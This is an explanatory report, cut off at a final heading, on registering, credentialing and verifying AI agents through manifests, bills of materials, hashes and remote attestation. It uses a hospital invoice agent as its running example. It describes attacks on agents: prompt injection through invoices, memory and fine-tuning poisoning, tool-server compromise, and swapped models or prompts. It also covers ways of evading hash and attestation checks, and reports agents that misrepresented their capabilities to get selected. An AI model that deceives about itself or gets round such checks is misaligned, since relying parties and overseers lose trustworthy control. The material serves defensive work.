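# Registering and credentialing AI agents before they take part in shared systems

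## What does it mean to register and credential an AI agent?

Registering an AI agent means entering it in a record that others can consult, with a description of the agent and the name of whoever is responsible for it. In credentialing, an issuer also examines the claims in the description and, if it accepts them, signs a record that the agent can present to others. Aircraft and websites already have similar systems. An aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance history, and browsers check a website's certificate before opening a secure connection. Researchers proposed comparable systems for AI agents in 2024. By late 2026 this had become a practical concern because several large companies had begun blocking agents.

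### An example and its vocabulary

Suppose a hospital's finance department runs an AI agent that handles supplier invoices and wants it to join a purchasing network, an online marketplace where the agents of hospitals and suppliers place orders and settle bills. The agent would pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros each without a person approving every payment. The other members would be acting on the agent's orders while knowing nothing about it.

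An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to take actions through tools or services, with limited human direction. The hospital's agent, for example, reads an invoice, compares it with the purchase order and instructs the bank to pay. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide such a system into three parts. A large language model does the planning. A harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. A scaffold gives the model its tools and memory. Together the parts run a loop of planning, acting and observing, and the report does not count a system without that loop as an agent. The division matters for registration because the hospital may buy the model from one company, buy the harness from another and write the scaffold itself, and a change to any of the three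 can alter what the agent does.

The sponsor is the person or organisation that registers an agent and is responsible for it. In this example, that is the hospital, even though it trained no model. A registry is the body or system that receives registrations, checks the evidence and records each agent's status. The purchasing network consults a registry to decide which agents to let in. A relying party is the agent, service or person that checks a credential before dealing with the agent that presents it, such as a supplier's sales agent about to accept an order from the hospital.

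The remaining terms come from computer security:

- A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if any bit of the file changes. If someone edits the hospital's settings file so that 5,000 becomes 50,000, the hash no longer matches the one on record.
- A digital signature is data made with a private key that lets anyone with the matching public key check who signed a message and that nobody has altered it. The hospital signs its application, and the registry checks the signature with the hospital's public key.
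- An attestation is a signed statement by some party or device that a fact about an agent holds. A testing laboratory might sign a statement that the agent refused every test invoice above 5,000 euros.
- A credential is a signed, checkable record that an issuer has accepted certain claims about an agent. The registry might sign one recording that the hospital answers for this agent and that the agent may pay invoices up to the ceiling until a given date.

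None of these tools ensures that a statement is true. The laboratory's signature on the report will still be valid even if the laboratory never ran its tests.

### Why companies began turning agents away

United Airlines, in *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), announced on 11 November that it would block unauthorised personal AI agents from its own platforms and from bookings made through travel agencies. The airline argued that customers who give an assistant their login details expose sensitive information, and that the assistant may then buy things or spend air miles by mistake. It added that the law requires a person to complete some steps, such as confirming at check-in that bags contain no explosives or other banned substances. According to Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*, an agent now needs the airline's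 prior written permission even when a person supervises it, and United does not yet work with any third-party agent. The airline's published rules do not cover how it will detect agents. United's permission also would not apply at other airlines, whereas any company could check a credential from a shared registry.

National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* recounts that a month earlier, between 13 and 20 October, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup came out against agents that log in as the customer, while Wells Fargo rewrote its terms to put the risk on the customer. A bank's systems cannot distinguish an agent using the customer's password from the customer. The agent has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. The press calls such passwords "account credentials", which invites confusion with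 a registry's credential. The registry's credential does nearly the opposite job, because it identifies the agent as an agent with a known sponsor and stated limits rather than letting it pass for its user.

Some companies also have commercial reasons to refuse agents. In CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt argued that United wants to avoid one more intermediary between itself and its passengers. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said, "I don't want to create another middleman." The banks have a similar worry, since agents could move idle balances into accounts that pay more interest, at a cost that one estimate in National Law Review put at $47 billion a year. A credential can address security concerns, but not a company's preference to avoid dealing with agents at all.

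Agent traffic is also still small. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* cites Uber's figures for the week of Halloween, when agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides out of 320 million trips and deliveries. So the demand for credentials comes more from what an agent could do inside an account than from the number of agents seeking access. Even so, a US draft bill that Senator Warner's office (2026) summarised in June would let the Federal Trade Commission authorise independent bodies to certify consumers' agents.

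The hospital's situation may turn out to be more common than that of personal assistants, though assistants get most of the press. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can govern every agent in a system it runs alone. Once several organisations put agents into a shared environment, none of them can govern every agent, and failures can arise between agents that no single member's controls can stop. The hospital and the suppliers cannot inspect each other's agents, so any assurance they have about each other has to come from outside.

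### From agent identifiers to certification

The research proposals came before these disputes. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggested three ways to let outsiders see who uses agents and for what: agent identifiers, live monitoring and activity logs. The deployer (the company that runs an agent for its users) would attach an identifier to the agent's outputs, for instance as a header on a request to a bank. The identifier could lead to an "agent card" listing the underlying system's test results and past incidents, the deployment's tools and goals, and the people and companies behind it.

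Two remarks in that paper already point towards a registry. A service might reject requests from agents that lack certain security guarantees, and the card should probably carry more information for riskier activities. The paper did not call for immediate adoption. It raised the concern that governments or deployers would use information about a person's agents for surveillance, since this can amount to information about the person.

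In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an ID that contains a unique string and any number of attributes, such as safety certifications or a link to earlier incidents. They argue that someone who receives an ID should believe it only if it arrived exactly as its author wrote it, the named author really wrote it, it belongs to the agent that presented it, and the author is trustworthy.

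Attackers can target each of the first three conditions. They can alter an ID in transit, forge one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine ID to their own agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. The third attack is harder to prevent because the hospital's credential still has a valid signature when a thief copies it onto other software. For this, the paper relies on existing standards that tie a signed claim to a particular piece of content. Cryptography can't help with the fourth condition.

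Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with IDs, in settings where AI systems move money or contact real people. They thought services should still admit systems without an ID, perhaps with a cap on how fast they can make requests. A network that refuses every agent without a credential is much stricter than what they recommended.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) introduced certification, by which they mean tools for making, verifying and revoking claims about an agent. Others can then avoid agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without a secure connection. The researchers expected strong demand from governments and from regulated fields such as health. They also considered alternatives, such as having a customer who cannot judge a programming agent in general test the code it delivers. Checking the result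 afterwards works less well for payments, because a hospital would discover that it had paid a fraudster only after the money was gone.

The same paper describes how TRUSTe, a company that certified the privacy practices of websites, often carried out none of the checks it claimed to perform. Research that Chan and colleagues cite found that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those without a certificate. When a certificate is easy to get, the sites with the most to hide have the most reason to want one, which economists call adverse selection. An agent registry with lax checks could have the same problem.

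### Four questions that are easy to confuse

The 2025 proposal distinguishes between the agent ID, which identifies an agent, "identity binding", which links the agent to a legal person, and certification, which covers nearly any other claim about the agent. Certification therefore includes both permissions and performance, and it helps to treat these separately.

| Question | Answer for the hospital | What settles it |
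|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | The third version of the hospital's invoice agent | An identifier, hashes and signatures |
| Who answers for it? | The hospital | Proof of the hospital's legal identity and a link from it to the agent |
| What may it do? | Pay supplier invoices of up to 5,000 euros | A decision by the hospital and the network |
| Does it do it well? | It pays the right supplier the right sum, once | Tests and a record of past conduct |

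An agent might pay the same 4,900-euro invoice twice even though it is the right agent, its sponsor is known, and each payment is within its spending limit. Checking its identity would not catch this, because the error is in how the agent did the work. Conversely, an agent may do excellent work for a sponsor whom nobody can find when something breaks.

To answer the second question, someone has to authenticate the person or company and then tie that identity to the agent or its actions. The identity need not be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it when needed, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

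What an agent is permitted to do can be stated with more certainty than how well it will perform. The people entitled to grant a permission can write down their decision, but performance has to be established empirically, and the science for doing so is weak. Among the sample claims in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, an agent's tools and authorised level of autonomy are fairly easy to state, while determining its capabilities after later modifications would probably require analysing its behaviour logs. The paper advises issuers to certify only what they can feasibly know, and expresses doubt that anyone can yet put useful bounds on the chance that an agent will ever break a safety constraint.

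### Model, version or running instance

A registry has to decide what counts as one agent before "Which agent is this?" has a single answer. The ID paper compares agents to aircraft, where some facts apply to every Boeing 747 and others only to the one with a particular tail number.

Registering the model takes the least work, because one entry, with one set of test results, can cover thousands of agents. But it leaves out most of what matters to a supplier, because two agents on the same model can have different tools, instructions and sponsors. The hospital might use one model both to pay invoices and to draft letters to patients.

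A version of an agent is a fixed combination of model, harness, scaffold, instructions and tools. A sponsor can describe it in full, a laboratory can test it, and a hash can show whether its files have changed. But every update creates a new version, and someone has to decide which updates need new approval. A registry entry for a version also applies equally to every running copy, including one that has gone wrong.

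In *IDs for AI Systems*, an instance corresponds to one user and one history of interaction, roughly a single chat session. Giving each instance its own ID is useful because two instances of the same version can behave differently, whether because of what their users asked, a malfunction, or an attacker who has hijacked one of them. If one run of the invoice agent reads an invoice with hidden instructions and starts paying a stranger, an instance ID lets the network stop that run and leave the others working. Instance IDs also help investigators when one instance starts others to share a task, provided that the new instances' IDs link back to the original.

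However, instances are numerous and short-lived, so a registry could hardly examine each one by hand. The deployer's software would have to issue the IDs automatically. Instance IDs also carry risks, since leaked activity logs could help attackers pick out valuable agents. The levels can be combined, because an instance's ID can include facts about the whole system. For the hospital, it probably makes sense for the registry to approve a version and for each running instance to have an ID that points back to that approval.

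### From documents to activation

With the version as the thing registered, the hospital's application goes through five steps.

1. Document. The hospital files a manifest, a structured file that software can read, which describes this version of the agent. It lists the model, the other components and the tools, and it states the 5,000-euro ceiling.
2. Verify. The registry confirms that the applicant really is the hospital, checks that the running system matches the manifest, and examines the test results.
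3. Assign a tier. The registry places the task in an evidence tier, a level of proof that rises with the harm the task could do. Paying invoices calls for more proof than looking up catalogue prices. If the evidence falls short, the hospital can supply more or ask for less, perhaps a lower ceiling.
4. Issue. The registry signs a credential that identifies the version, the hospital, the permitted task and an expiry date.
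5. Activate. The agent's status changes, and only now can it start work or enter the network.

Issuing and activating are separate steps because a credential has no effect until something checks it. If the hospital's servers run the agent without checking its credential and the network admits any agent, the registry has documented the agent but can't control it. The registry also needs a way to withdraw a credential before it expires, which is called revocation. If the hospital switches to a newer model a month later, the manifest no longer describes the agent that is running, and the hospital has to repeat the process, starting with the documents.

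## What must a sponsor document about what the agent is made of?

The hospital's manifest has to describe one version of the invoice agent in enough detail that an outsider could tell when it has become a different agent. Software makers already write a similar document, a software bill of materials, for ordinary programs. It leaves out several things that shape an agent's behaviour, and researchers and governments have proposed extensions to cover them.

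### How a software bill of materials works

Most programs contain code that other people wrote. A developer who needs to read PDF invoices installs a package to do it, and that package depends on others, which have their own dependencies. A bill of materials records this hierarchy in a form that software can read. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency published in July with 17 partner agencies, lists the fields a bill of materials should contain. Nine describe the document itself, such as its author, signature and date. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm and links to other components.

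Suppose someone discovers a security flaw in the PDF package. A hospital with bills of materials for its software can search them for the package instead of asking every supplier. If the package isn't on a program's list, the hospital should also be able to conclude that the program is safe from this flaw. That conclusion is sound only if the list is complete, so CISA now asks for components at every depth, not just the top level as in the 2021 edition. Each new release of the software needs a new list.

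A correctly signed list may still be incomplete because its author can forget a component. CISA therefore points to other checks, such as analysing the finished program for components missing from the list. CISA also lets authors leave out files that are not code, which is reasonable for most software, but an agent's instructions may be in one of those files.

### What belongs on an agent's list

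The hospital's own scaffold and the harness it bought control which text reaches the model, which tool calls go through and when the agent stops. If the manifest covered only the model, a programmer could delete the step that compares an invoice with its purchase order, and every entry would still be correct. Changes to the underlying packages could go unrecorded in the same way. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that agent frameworks depend on dozens of packages, and that an attacker can get in by hijacking a maintainer's account or publishing a package under a lookalike name.

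The manifest has to record the model's version as well as its name, because two versions may read the same ambiguous invoice differently. It also has to record any fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Chu cites work by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to let an attacker steer a model with a trigger phrase. Chu also cites Qi and colleagues, who found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. So if the hospital fine-tuned the model on its own past invoices, the provider's published test results might no longer apply.

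The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the agent receives before any task. Without changing any code, the hospital could edit one sentence of the prompt so that the agent no longer asks a person when a supplier's bank details change. The prompt's origin also matters because organisations often reuse templates, and anyone who compromises a template library can pass hidden instructions to every agent that uses its templates.

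Memory, meaning what the agent keeps from one task to the next, is harder to document. Chu describes attacks in which a document that an agent reads today corrupts its memory and changes its behaviour weeks later. The manifest can record the agent's starting memory, but not what that memory will later contain. In advance, the hospital can at most state what the agent may store and who can inspect or clear it.

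Tools determine what the agent can do beyond producing text. Many agents get theirs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A tool server offers tools with written descriptions, which the agent reads as part of its instructions, so whoever runs the server can influence the agent before it uses any tool. Chu recounts an incident in which a compromised email server copied outgoing messages to an attacker by adding a hidden recipient. A manifest entry reading "sends email" would have been accurate before and after the attack, so a useful entry also gives the server's operator, version and hash.

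The hospital should also list any other agents that its agent consults. If a fraud-checking agent can clear payments, an update to it can change which invoices the hospital pays, even though the hospital has changed nothing.

An agent's access can depend on who is responsible for it. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, found that company agents usually run with the access rights of whoever created them. One of their interviewees, an AI governance professional in healthcare, explained that someone with access to patient records can build an agent and share it with a colleague who lacks that access, and the colleague can then get the records through the agent. The manifest should therefore identify whose access the agent uses and who can stop it.

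The nearest thing to an official list is the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines on bills of materials for AI. They cover models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures, performance and the flow of data between components, including the protocols through which agents communicate. They have no separate entry for the system prompt or for memory. The group considered adding an entry for a system's level of autonomy, which would help in judging how much damage a compromised system could do, but decided against it for now.

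### The Agent Bill of Materials and TAIBOM

Chu proposes an Agent Bill of Materials that fills some of these gaps. A valid one must list the model's name and version, a hash of the system prompt and its source, the name and version of each tool, and the usual details of software packages. Chu's sample entry for a file server also contains a hash, the folders the server may read or write, a signature and the date of its last audit.

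Documenting fine-tuning data and initial memory is optional in this scheme. That seems too lenient, because Chu's own survey describes attacks through both. A registry could require the training data field but accept "unknown", since a sponsor that bought its model ready-made may well know nothing about that data.

Many companies do not release their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so a customer cannot compute a hash of them. Chu proposes that the provider instead issue a certificate tying the model's name to one version of its online service, much as a website's certificate ties a name to a key. The hospital would then have to trust the provider to be honest. Chu has published a schema and a program that checks files against it, but leaves software that would generate the list automatically to future work. No standards body has adopted the scheme.

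*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness. An ordinary list can name a dataset and a set of weights without any proof that the dataset produced the weights. *TAIBOM* gives every item a signed record with a version and a hash, and links each record to the items it came from. The chain starts with training datasets, which the developer groups into a pack. The pack and the training code define a trained system, which produces the weights. The weights link to a configuration, and the configuration and the operating code make up the system that customers use.

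If someone swaps the weights after training, their hash no longer matches the signed record. When a security flaw turns up in a training library, the developer can follow the links to every model that depended on it. Safronov and colleagues compare this with model cards, the self-reported descriptions that developers publish of their models without such checks.

The guarantees depend on each component being sound when it is first signed. If an attacker poisons a dataset before its owner signs it, every later record will still verify. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't use "trusted" to mean secure, and they leave open how to recall attestations once a component turns out to be bad. For datasets too large to sign in full, they suggest signing samples, but a sample could easily miss 100 poisoned examples. TAIBOM's data model also has no separate records for tools, prompts or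 memory, so the hospital would need something like Chu's list alongside it.

### AgentHub's manifest and evidence records

A registry needs to combine this inventory with a description of what the agent does and how others can reach it. Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025), in *AgentHub*, designed a manifest for that purpose as part of a prototype registry where people and software look for agents to reuse. Their example is an agent that reviews proposed changes to computer code. The manifest has these fields:

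- The identifier is a stable name for the agent, which the registry combines with a version number.
- Capabilities describe each thing the agent can do, with the format of its inputs and outputs. The example agent takes in a code repository and a proposed change, and returns a review and a corrected version. Its constraints include a ban on writing directly to the main copy of the code.
- Protocol bindings give the address at which others can reach the agent, the protocol to use and the method of logging in. The example has one binding for MCP and another for A2A, a protocol for messages between agents.
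- Permissions and preconditions cover the networks, files, tools and data that the agent may use, and the conditions that must hold before it runs.
- Dependencies list the components in the style of a software bill of materials.
- The lifecycle state shows whether this version is active, deprecated, retired or revoked.
- The evidence policy states what kinds of proof a reader should expect and how to judge whether the proof is still fresh.
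- Optional extensions hold descriptions in the native format of other systems, so that nothing gets lost in translation.

When a sponsor publishes a manifest, the registry checks that the fields follow the schema. It then rewrites the file in a standard layout, so that a stray space doesn't change the hash, and stores the file under its hash. Any later edit therefore counts as a new manifest. The registry keeps changeable information, such as search indexes and current status, outside the stored file. It records each status change, with a date and a reason, in an append-only log.

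The sponsor puts test results in separate evidence records. Each record identifies one version of the agent and includes the hash of its manifest. It describes the method, including the version of the testing software, and the inputs, such as settings and random seeds, so that someone else can rerun the test. It also includes the outputs with their hashes and, if available, attestations from other parties. If the hospital submits a record from version 2 of the invoice agent in support of version 3, the registry's software can reject it without anyone reading the report.

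A schema check can confirm that the hospital filled in the fields properly, but not that the entries are true. In a small trial with eight agents and 24 requests, Pautsch and colleagues saw agents misrepresent their capabilities in ways that could get them selected. Searching the agents' written descriptions put the right agent first 83% of the time. Adding a stage that interviewed the leading candidates lowered that figure to 74% and raised the average time per request from about half a second to 101 seconds. The trial tested search rather than evidence records, but it suggests that a registry shouldn't rely on an agent's account of itself.

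The required fields that Pautsch and colleagues list include neither the system prompt nor a responsible person. A registry would need both fields to make sponsors accountable.

### Deriving the list from source code

A sponsor who writes a manifest by hand can forget or hide a component. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the list of components from the agent's source code without running it, a method called static analysis. Ordinary static analysis works poorly on agents because, in the code, giving an agent a tool may look like just adding a name to a list. Only the framework, the library the developer used to build the agent, treats that list as permission to use the tool.

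AgentFlow contains rules for 143 such constructs in five popular frameworks. It first finds the code that defines agents, prompts, models, tools and memory, and traces each name back to its definition. It then draws a graph showing which components belong to each agent, which agents can hand work to which others, and where information can travel.

In the researchers' example, one agent searches the web and can pass its work to a second agent that sends email, and the two share a memory. Unlike a plain list of the two agents and two tools, the graph shows that text from a web page could influence an email and that a person has to approve each email before it goes out.

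Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 100 projects. It completed 98 and found 2,295 components and 1,008 links between them. For the same projects, a tool from the company Trusera produced 3,615 entries, none of which were agents, prompts or tools, and Cisco's tool found 141 components and 22 links. These counts don't measure how many of the findings were correct.

Better evidence of accuracy comes from a related task. Across 5,399 agent programs, AgentFlow reported 238 projects in which text from a prompt could steer a sensitive tool. The researchers checked 100 of the reports by hand and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the other 27, AgentFlow had traced the connection correctly but overrated the tool's danger. They also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not reported, and found nine risks it had missed. A typical analysis took 14 seconds, so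 a registry could run one on every application if sponsors hand over their code.

The misses came mostly from developers' custom code and from tools that a program attaches while running. AgentFlow also works only on Python programs in the five frameworks, and it excludes agents that people build in low-code products with little or no programming.

Static analysis can't identify every tool an agent may use at run time, because some of that information is not in the code. Under MCP, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, an agent requests the server's list of tools when it connects. The source code may contain only the server's address. *AutoMOOSE* (2026) presents a system of agents for materials simulations in which even the prompts contain no fixed tool names. A newly added tool becomes available at once to any agent with permission to call it. This is convenient in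 a laboratory, and the system allows only one agent to use the tools that launch or modify simulations. But for an agent that pays invoices, it would be safer for the manifest to name every permitted tool and for the harness to refuse all others.

### What companies want from an inventory

Elsayed and Jones interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents, and surveyed 370 executives. Almost all the interviewees agreed that a company must start with an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. At some companies, non-technical staff had created thousands of agents with low-code products, and AgentFlow does not cover agents made this way.

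The interviewees also wanted each agent to have an "agent card", similar to a nutrition label. The card would list the agent's owner, its developer, a risk assessment, its level of autonomy, and the tools and other agents it interacts with. It would also include evidence that the agent has no more access than its task requires. Some interviewees also asked for dependency graphs to see which agents a failure would affect indirectly.

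In the survey, about 80% of the executives rated automatic blocking of agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical, and 76% rated audit trails the same way. These are controls on running agents, whereas the case for inventories and cards comes from the ten interviews. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Companies probably want to know which agents they have, but the study is weaker evidence that they would show the list to anyone else.

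### Trade secrets and help for attackers

Sponsors have good reasons to hesitate when a registry asks them to document what an agent is made of. A competitor could copy a carefully written system prompt or learn where a company got its training data. An attacker could look up which of the agent's packages have known flaws and which tool servers are worth compromising.

The usual reply is to restrict who can see the list. CISA accepts access controls on bills of materials as long as authorised parties can still get the data and use it in their security tools. It also asks authors to mark each missing item as "unknown" or "withheld". This distinction is useful to a registry because a sponsor that doesn't know what is in its agent poses a different problem from one that knows but won't disclose it. CISA also asks authors to have a process for recipients to ask about redacted security information.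 A recipient may treat the list as incomplete if the author withholds something essential.

Sponsors could also disclose the full manifest only to the registry's examiners. The purchasing network would see just the hospital's name and the agent's version, permitted task and status. This would limit what competitors learn, but it would make the registry a target because it would hold the details of every member's payment agents.

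Chu's proposal partly avoids this problem by requiring a hash of the system prompt instead of its text. The registry can use the hash to detect changes without reading the prompt, but it can't tell from the hash whether the prompt instructs the agent to skip a fraud check. That may be acceptable for an agent that only looks up catalogue prices. If the agent pays invoices, somebody at the registry should read the prompt.

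The objection is a strong argument against publishing complete manifests but a fairly weak one against filing them in confidence. Secrecy also creates a security risk, because organisations without a component list respond more slowly when a new flaw is discovered.

### A manifest for the hospital's agent

A short version of the hospital's manifest might look like this, with invented names and shortened hashes:

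```yaml
agent: invoice-agent
version: 3
sponsor: Example Hospital
task: pay supplier invoices
limit_per_invoice_eur: 5000

model:
  name: example-model
  version: 2026-09-14
  weights_hash: unknown        # provider's certificate attached
  training_data: unknown
  fine_tuning_by_sponsor: none
harness:
  name: example-harness
  version: 4.2
  hash: sha256:71c0...
scaffold:
  hash: sha256:e95b...
  packages: packages-v3.json   # software bill of materials
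system_prompt:
  author: hospital finance department
  hash: sha256:08fd...
  text: withheld               # registry examiners only
memory:
  at_start: approved supplier list, sha256:c3a7...
  may_store: payment history
tools:
  - {name: invoice-reader, version: 2.1, operator: hospital, access: read}
  - {name: purchase-orders, version: 5.0, operator: hospital, access: read}
  - {name: bank-payments, version: 1.8, operator: bank, access: pay}
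new_tools_at_run_time: refuse
agents_called:
  - {name: fraud-check, version: 7, operator: purchasing network}
access_rights: own account, not an employee's
evidence_expected: payment tests on this version, under 90 days old

# Registry entry, stored outside the hashed manifest
contacts:
  owner: A. Jansen, head of accounts payable
  can_stop_agent: finance duty desk, at all hours
status: submitted
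```

The hospital writes "unknown" for the weights and training data because the model's provider has not shared them. It writes "withheld" for the prompt because it has the text but shows it only to the registry.

The contacts are outside the hashed part because AgentHub ties each evidence record to the manifest's hash. If the hash covered the owner's name, the hospital would have to redo its payment tests whenever that person changed jobs. But an edit to the system prompt should break the link to the old tests, because they no longer describe the agent that would be paying the invoices.

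## What do code and model hashes prove about the agent that is running?

The hospital's manifest contains hashes of its scaffold, harness and system prompt. If a later check produces the same hashes, the files are the ones the registry approved. It is harder to establish that the agent answering the network's requests is using those files. If the model runs on another company's servers, the hospital has no weights to hash.

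### How a registry records and compares hashes

A hash function such as SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. For the hospital, the procedure would go like this:

1. The hospital freezes version 3 of the agent and computes a hash of each file. If it holds the model's weights, these may fill dozens of files, so it hashes each one and then hashes the list.
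2. It puts the hashes in the manifest, signs the manifest and sends it to the registry.
3. The registry recomputes the hashes from its own copies of the files. Its examiners also read the prompt at this stage.
4. The registry stores the manifest with the approval.
5. Before the agent starts, a checking program hashes the files on the hospital's server and compares the results with the stored values. If any of them differ, the agent does not start.

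Comparing hashes requires no judgement, so a machine can do it each time the agent starts. But the comparison doesn't show how large a change is, because two prompts that differ by one space have hashes as different as those of two unrelated files.

### Three changes to the invoice agent

Suppose someone in the finance department deletes the line that tells the agent to ask a person before paying a supplier whose bank details have changed. The new hash begins with, say, b41c instead of the 08fd on record, so the agent does not start. Hashes are good at catching such changes, which do happen. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which X users received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

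The hospital would get the same alarm if it corrected a spelling mistake. Many agents also insert the date or a user's name into their prompt, which would change its hash every day. For these agents, the registry should record the hashes of the template and the code that fills it in.

For the second case, suppose the hospital runs the model itself and wants to save memory. Each weight often takes up 16 bits, and storing it in 4 bits instead, a form of quantisation, cuts the memory needed for the weights by roughly three quarters. The model has the same name and perhaps gives mostly the same answers, but its file now has a different hash. The mismatch proves that these are not the weights the laboratory tested, but it does not show whether the agent now misreads more invoices. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that quantised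 models can perform worse and introduce safety risks, so it would be wise to register each precision as a separate version with its own tests.

A file check can also miss a change in the model's precision. Some software loads a 16-bit file and converts it to lower precision in memory, so the file on disk still matches even though the running model is less precise. To catch this, the registry would also have to hash the settings that control the conversion.

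In the third case, the hospital can only send text to the model and receive text back through a provider's interface. The hospital can hash its own settings file, which specifies a model and version, and a match proves that the agent requests that model. But the provider decides what answers the request. It might use a lower-precision copy, add its own instructions to the hospital's prompt, or send some requests to a cheaper model at busy times. The hash would still match in each case, because none of these changes affects the hospital's files.

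### A simulation of checks on model, tools and prompt

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured how much it helps to compare an agent's components with approved versions. Before an agent's model runs, ATI compares the model with the approved one, a web search tool with its approved code, and a hash of the system prompt with the hash on record. They simulated eight organisations whose agents do university office work, such as admissions and financial aid, and attacked two of them. Each attack used five models and five wordings, with three repetitions.

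With its checks on, ATI stopped every attack that swapped the model, poisoned a search tool or altered the system prompt. Without them, agents still resisted the poisoned tool in 81% of trials and the altered prompt in 27%, but swapping the model always worked because the substitute carried out the task.

The 100% figures are true almost by definition, since an equality test detects any difference in what it compares. The lower figures are more informative because they show that a model's own caution is a poor substitute for a check. The tool check identifies approved code only by its module and function names, so an attacker who rewrote the function but kept its name would presumably get past it. Checking a hash of the tool's code would catch the change.

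Nguyen and Husain say they do not measure binaries (compiled programs), containers (the packages in which programs run) or the host computer. In the simulation, the check ran inside the same process as the agent, and only once, when a request first entered the federation. They have also released a software package in which the calling agent's host signs a report of what the agent is running, and the receiving organisation compares it with the approved values. This catches unauthorised changes if the host reports accurately, but a compromised host can sign a false report.

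### From the file to the running process

Any registry that relies on file hashes has that weakness. A registered hash describes a file but doesn't show which program is running in the memory of the hospital's server, which the purchasing network can't inspect. The hospital, or someone who has broken into the server, could keep the approved files on disk for the checking program to read while running something else. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the result as an agent that presents valid credentials while running a compromised model.

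Remote attestation narrows this gap by having the processor measure the software. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that even the operating system cannot read or alter. When software starts there, the processor hashes the code and settings as they load. The resulting hash is called a measurement. The network sends a nonce, a random number it has not used before, and the processor signs a report containing both. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The network checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with the one in the registry.

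Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection must cover them too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system that combines a report from the Intel processor with one from the Nvidia GPU and encrypts the traffic between them.

Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), measures in layers because remeasuring everything after each change would be slow. It starts with the platform and adds the agent's code, the models, any adapters (small files of fine-tuning adjustments), the policy and the user's input, computing only what is new. A report can also cover a single response. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), a public program runs in the protected area and includes a commitment to its input and output in the report, so a user can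 confirm that a safety filter ran when the agent produced that response. With a similar design, the hospital could attach a report to each payment order.

### What the network still has to trust

The network first has to trust the chip maker to protect its keys and build hardware that resists attack. According to SecurityWeek, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. With those keys, an attacker can run AI workloads with no protection while the attestation still passes. The attack, described on Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* page, requires physical access to the machine. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

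Getting physical access to the server is harder for an outside thief than for a dishonest sponsor. A hospital that runs the agent on its own server already has that access and may have a motive to cheat. The network might therefore give more weight to a report from a cloud company's machine, which the hospital's staff cannot open.

The network's operators must also know what the measured software does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that proving secret code ran correctly does not show that the code has a particular property. A registry can help by having its examiners read the code in confidence and publish only the approved measurement. The survey also suggests having a language model inspect the code inside a trusted execution environment and release only a score. Either way, the measurement covers only what loaded at the start, so if the approved program later downloads a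 plug-in without measuring it, the plug-in will not appear in the report.

Finally, each challenge needs a new nonce, or the hospital could replay last week's report after replacing the agent. The report should also include the key that protects the agent's connection to the network. Otherwise the hospital could forward the challenge to an approved machine and carry on the conversation from a different machine.

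The measured slowdown varies widely. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, found that Nvidia's B200 chips lost about 1 to 3% of their output with well-configured software and 30 to 40% with stock software. They did not measure start-up or attestation time. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports losses of 4 to 8% on the older H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger gaps on the same chip. At a fixed rate of requests, a small model produced 17.7% more text without protection, and a larger one produced 21.1% more. They suggest reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity as a starting point.

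A hospital that pays a few hundred invoices a day would hardly notice any of these delays. It would probably spend more effort keeping the list of approved measurements current, since every software update produces a new measurement.

### BAID and proof of execution

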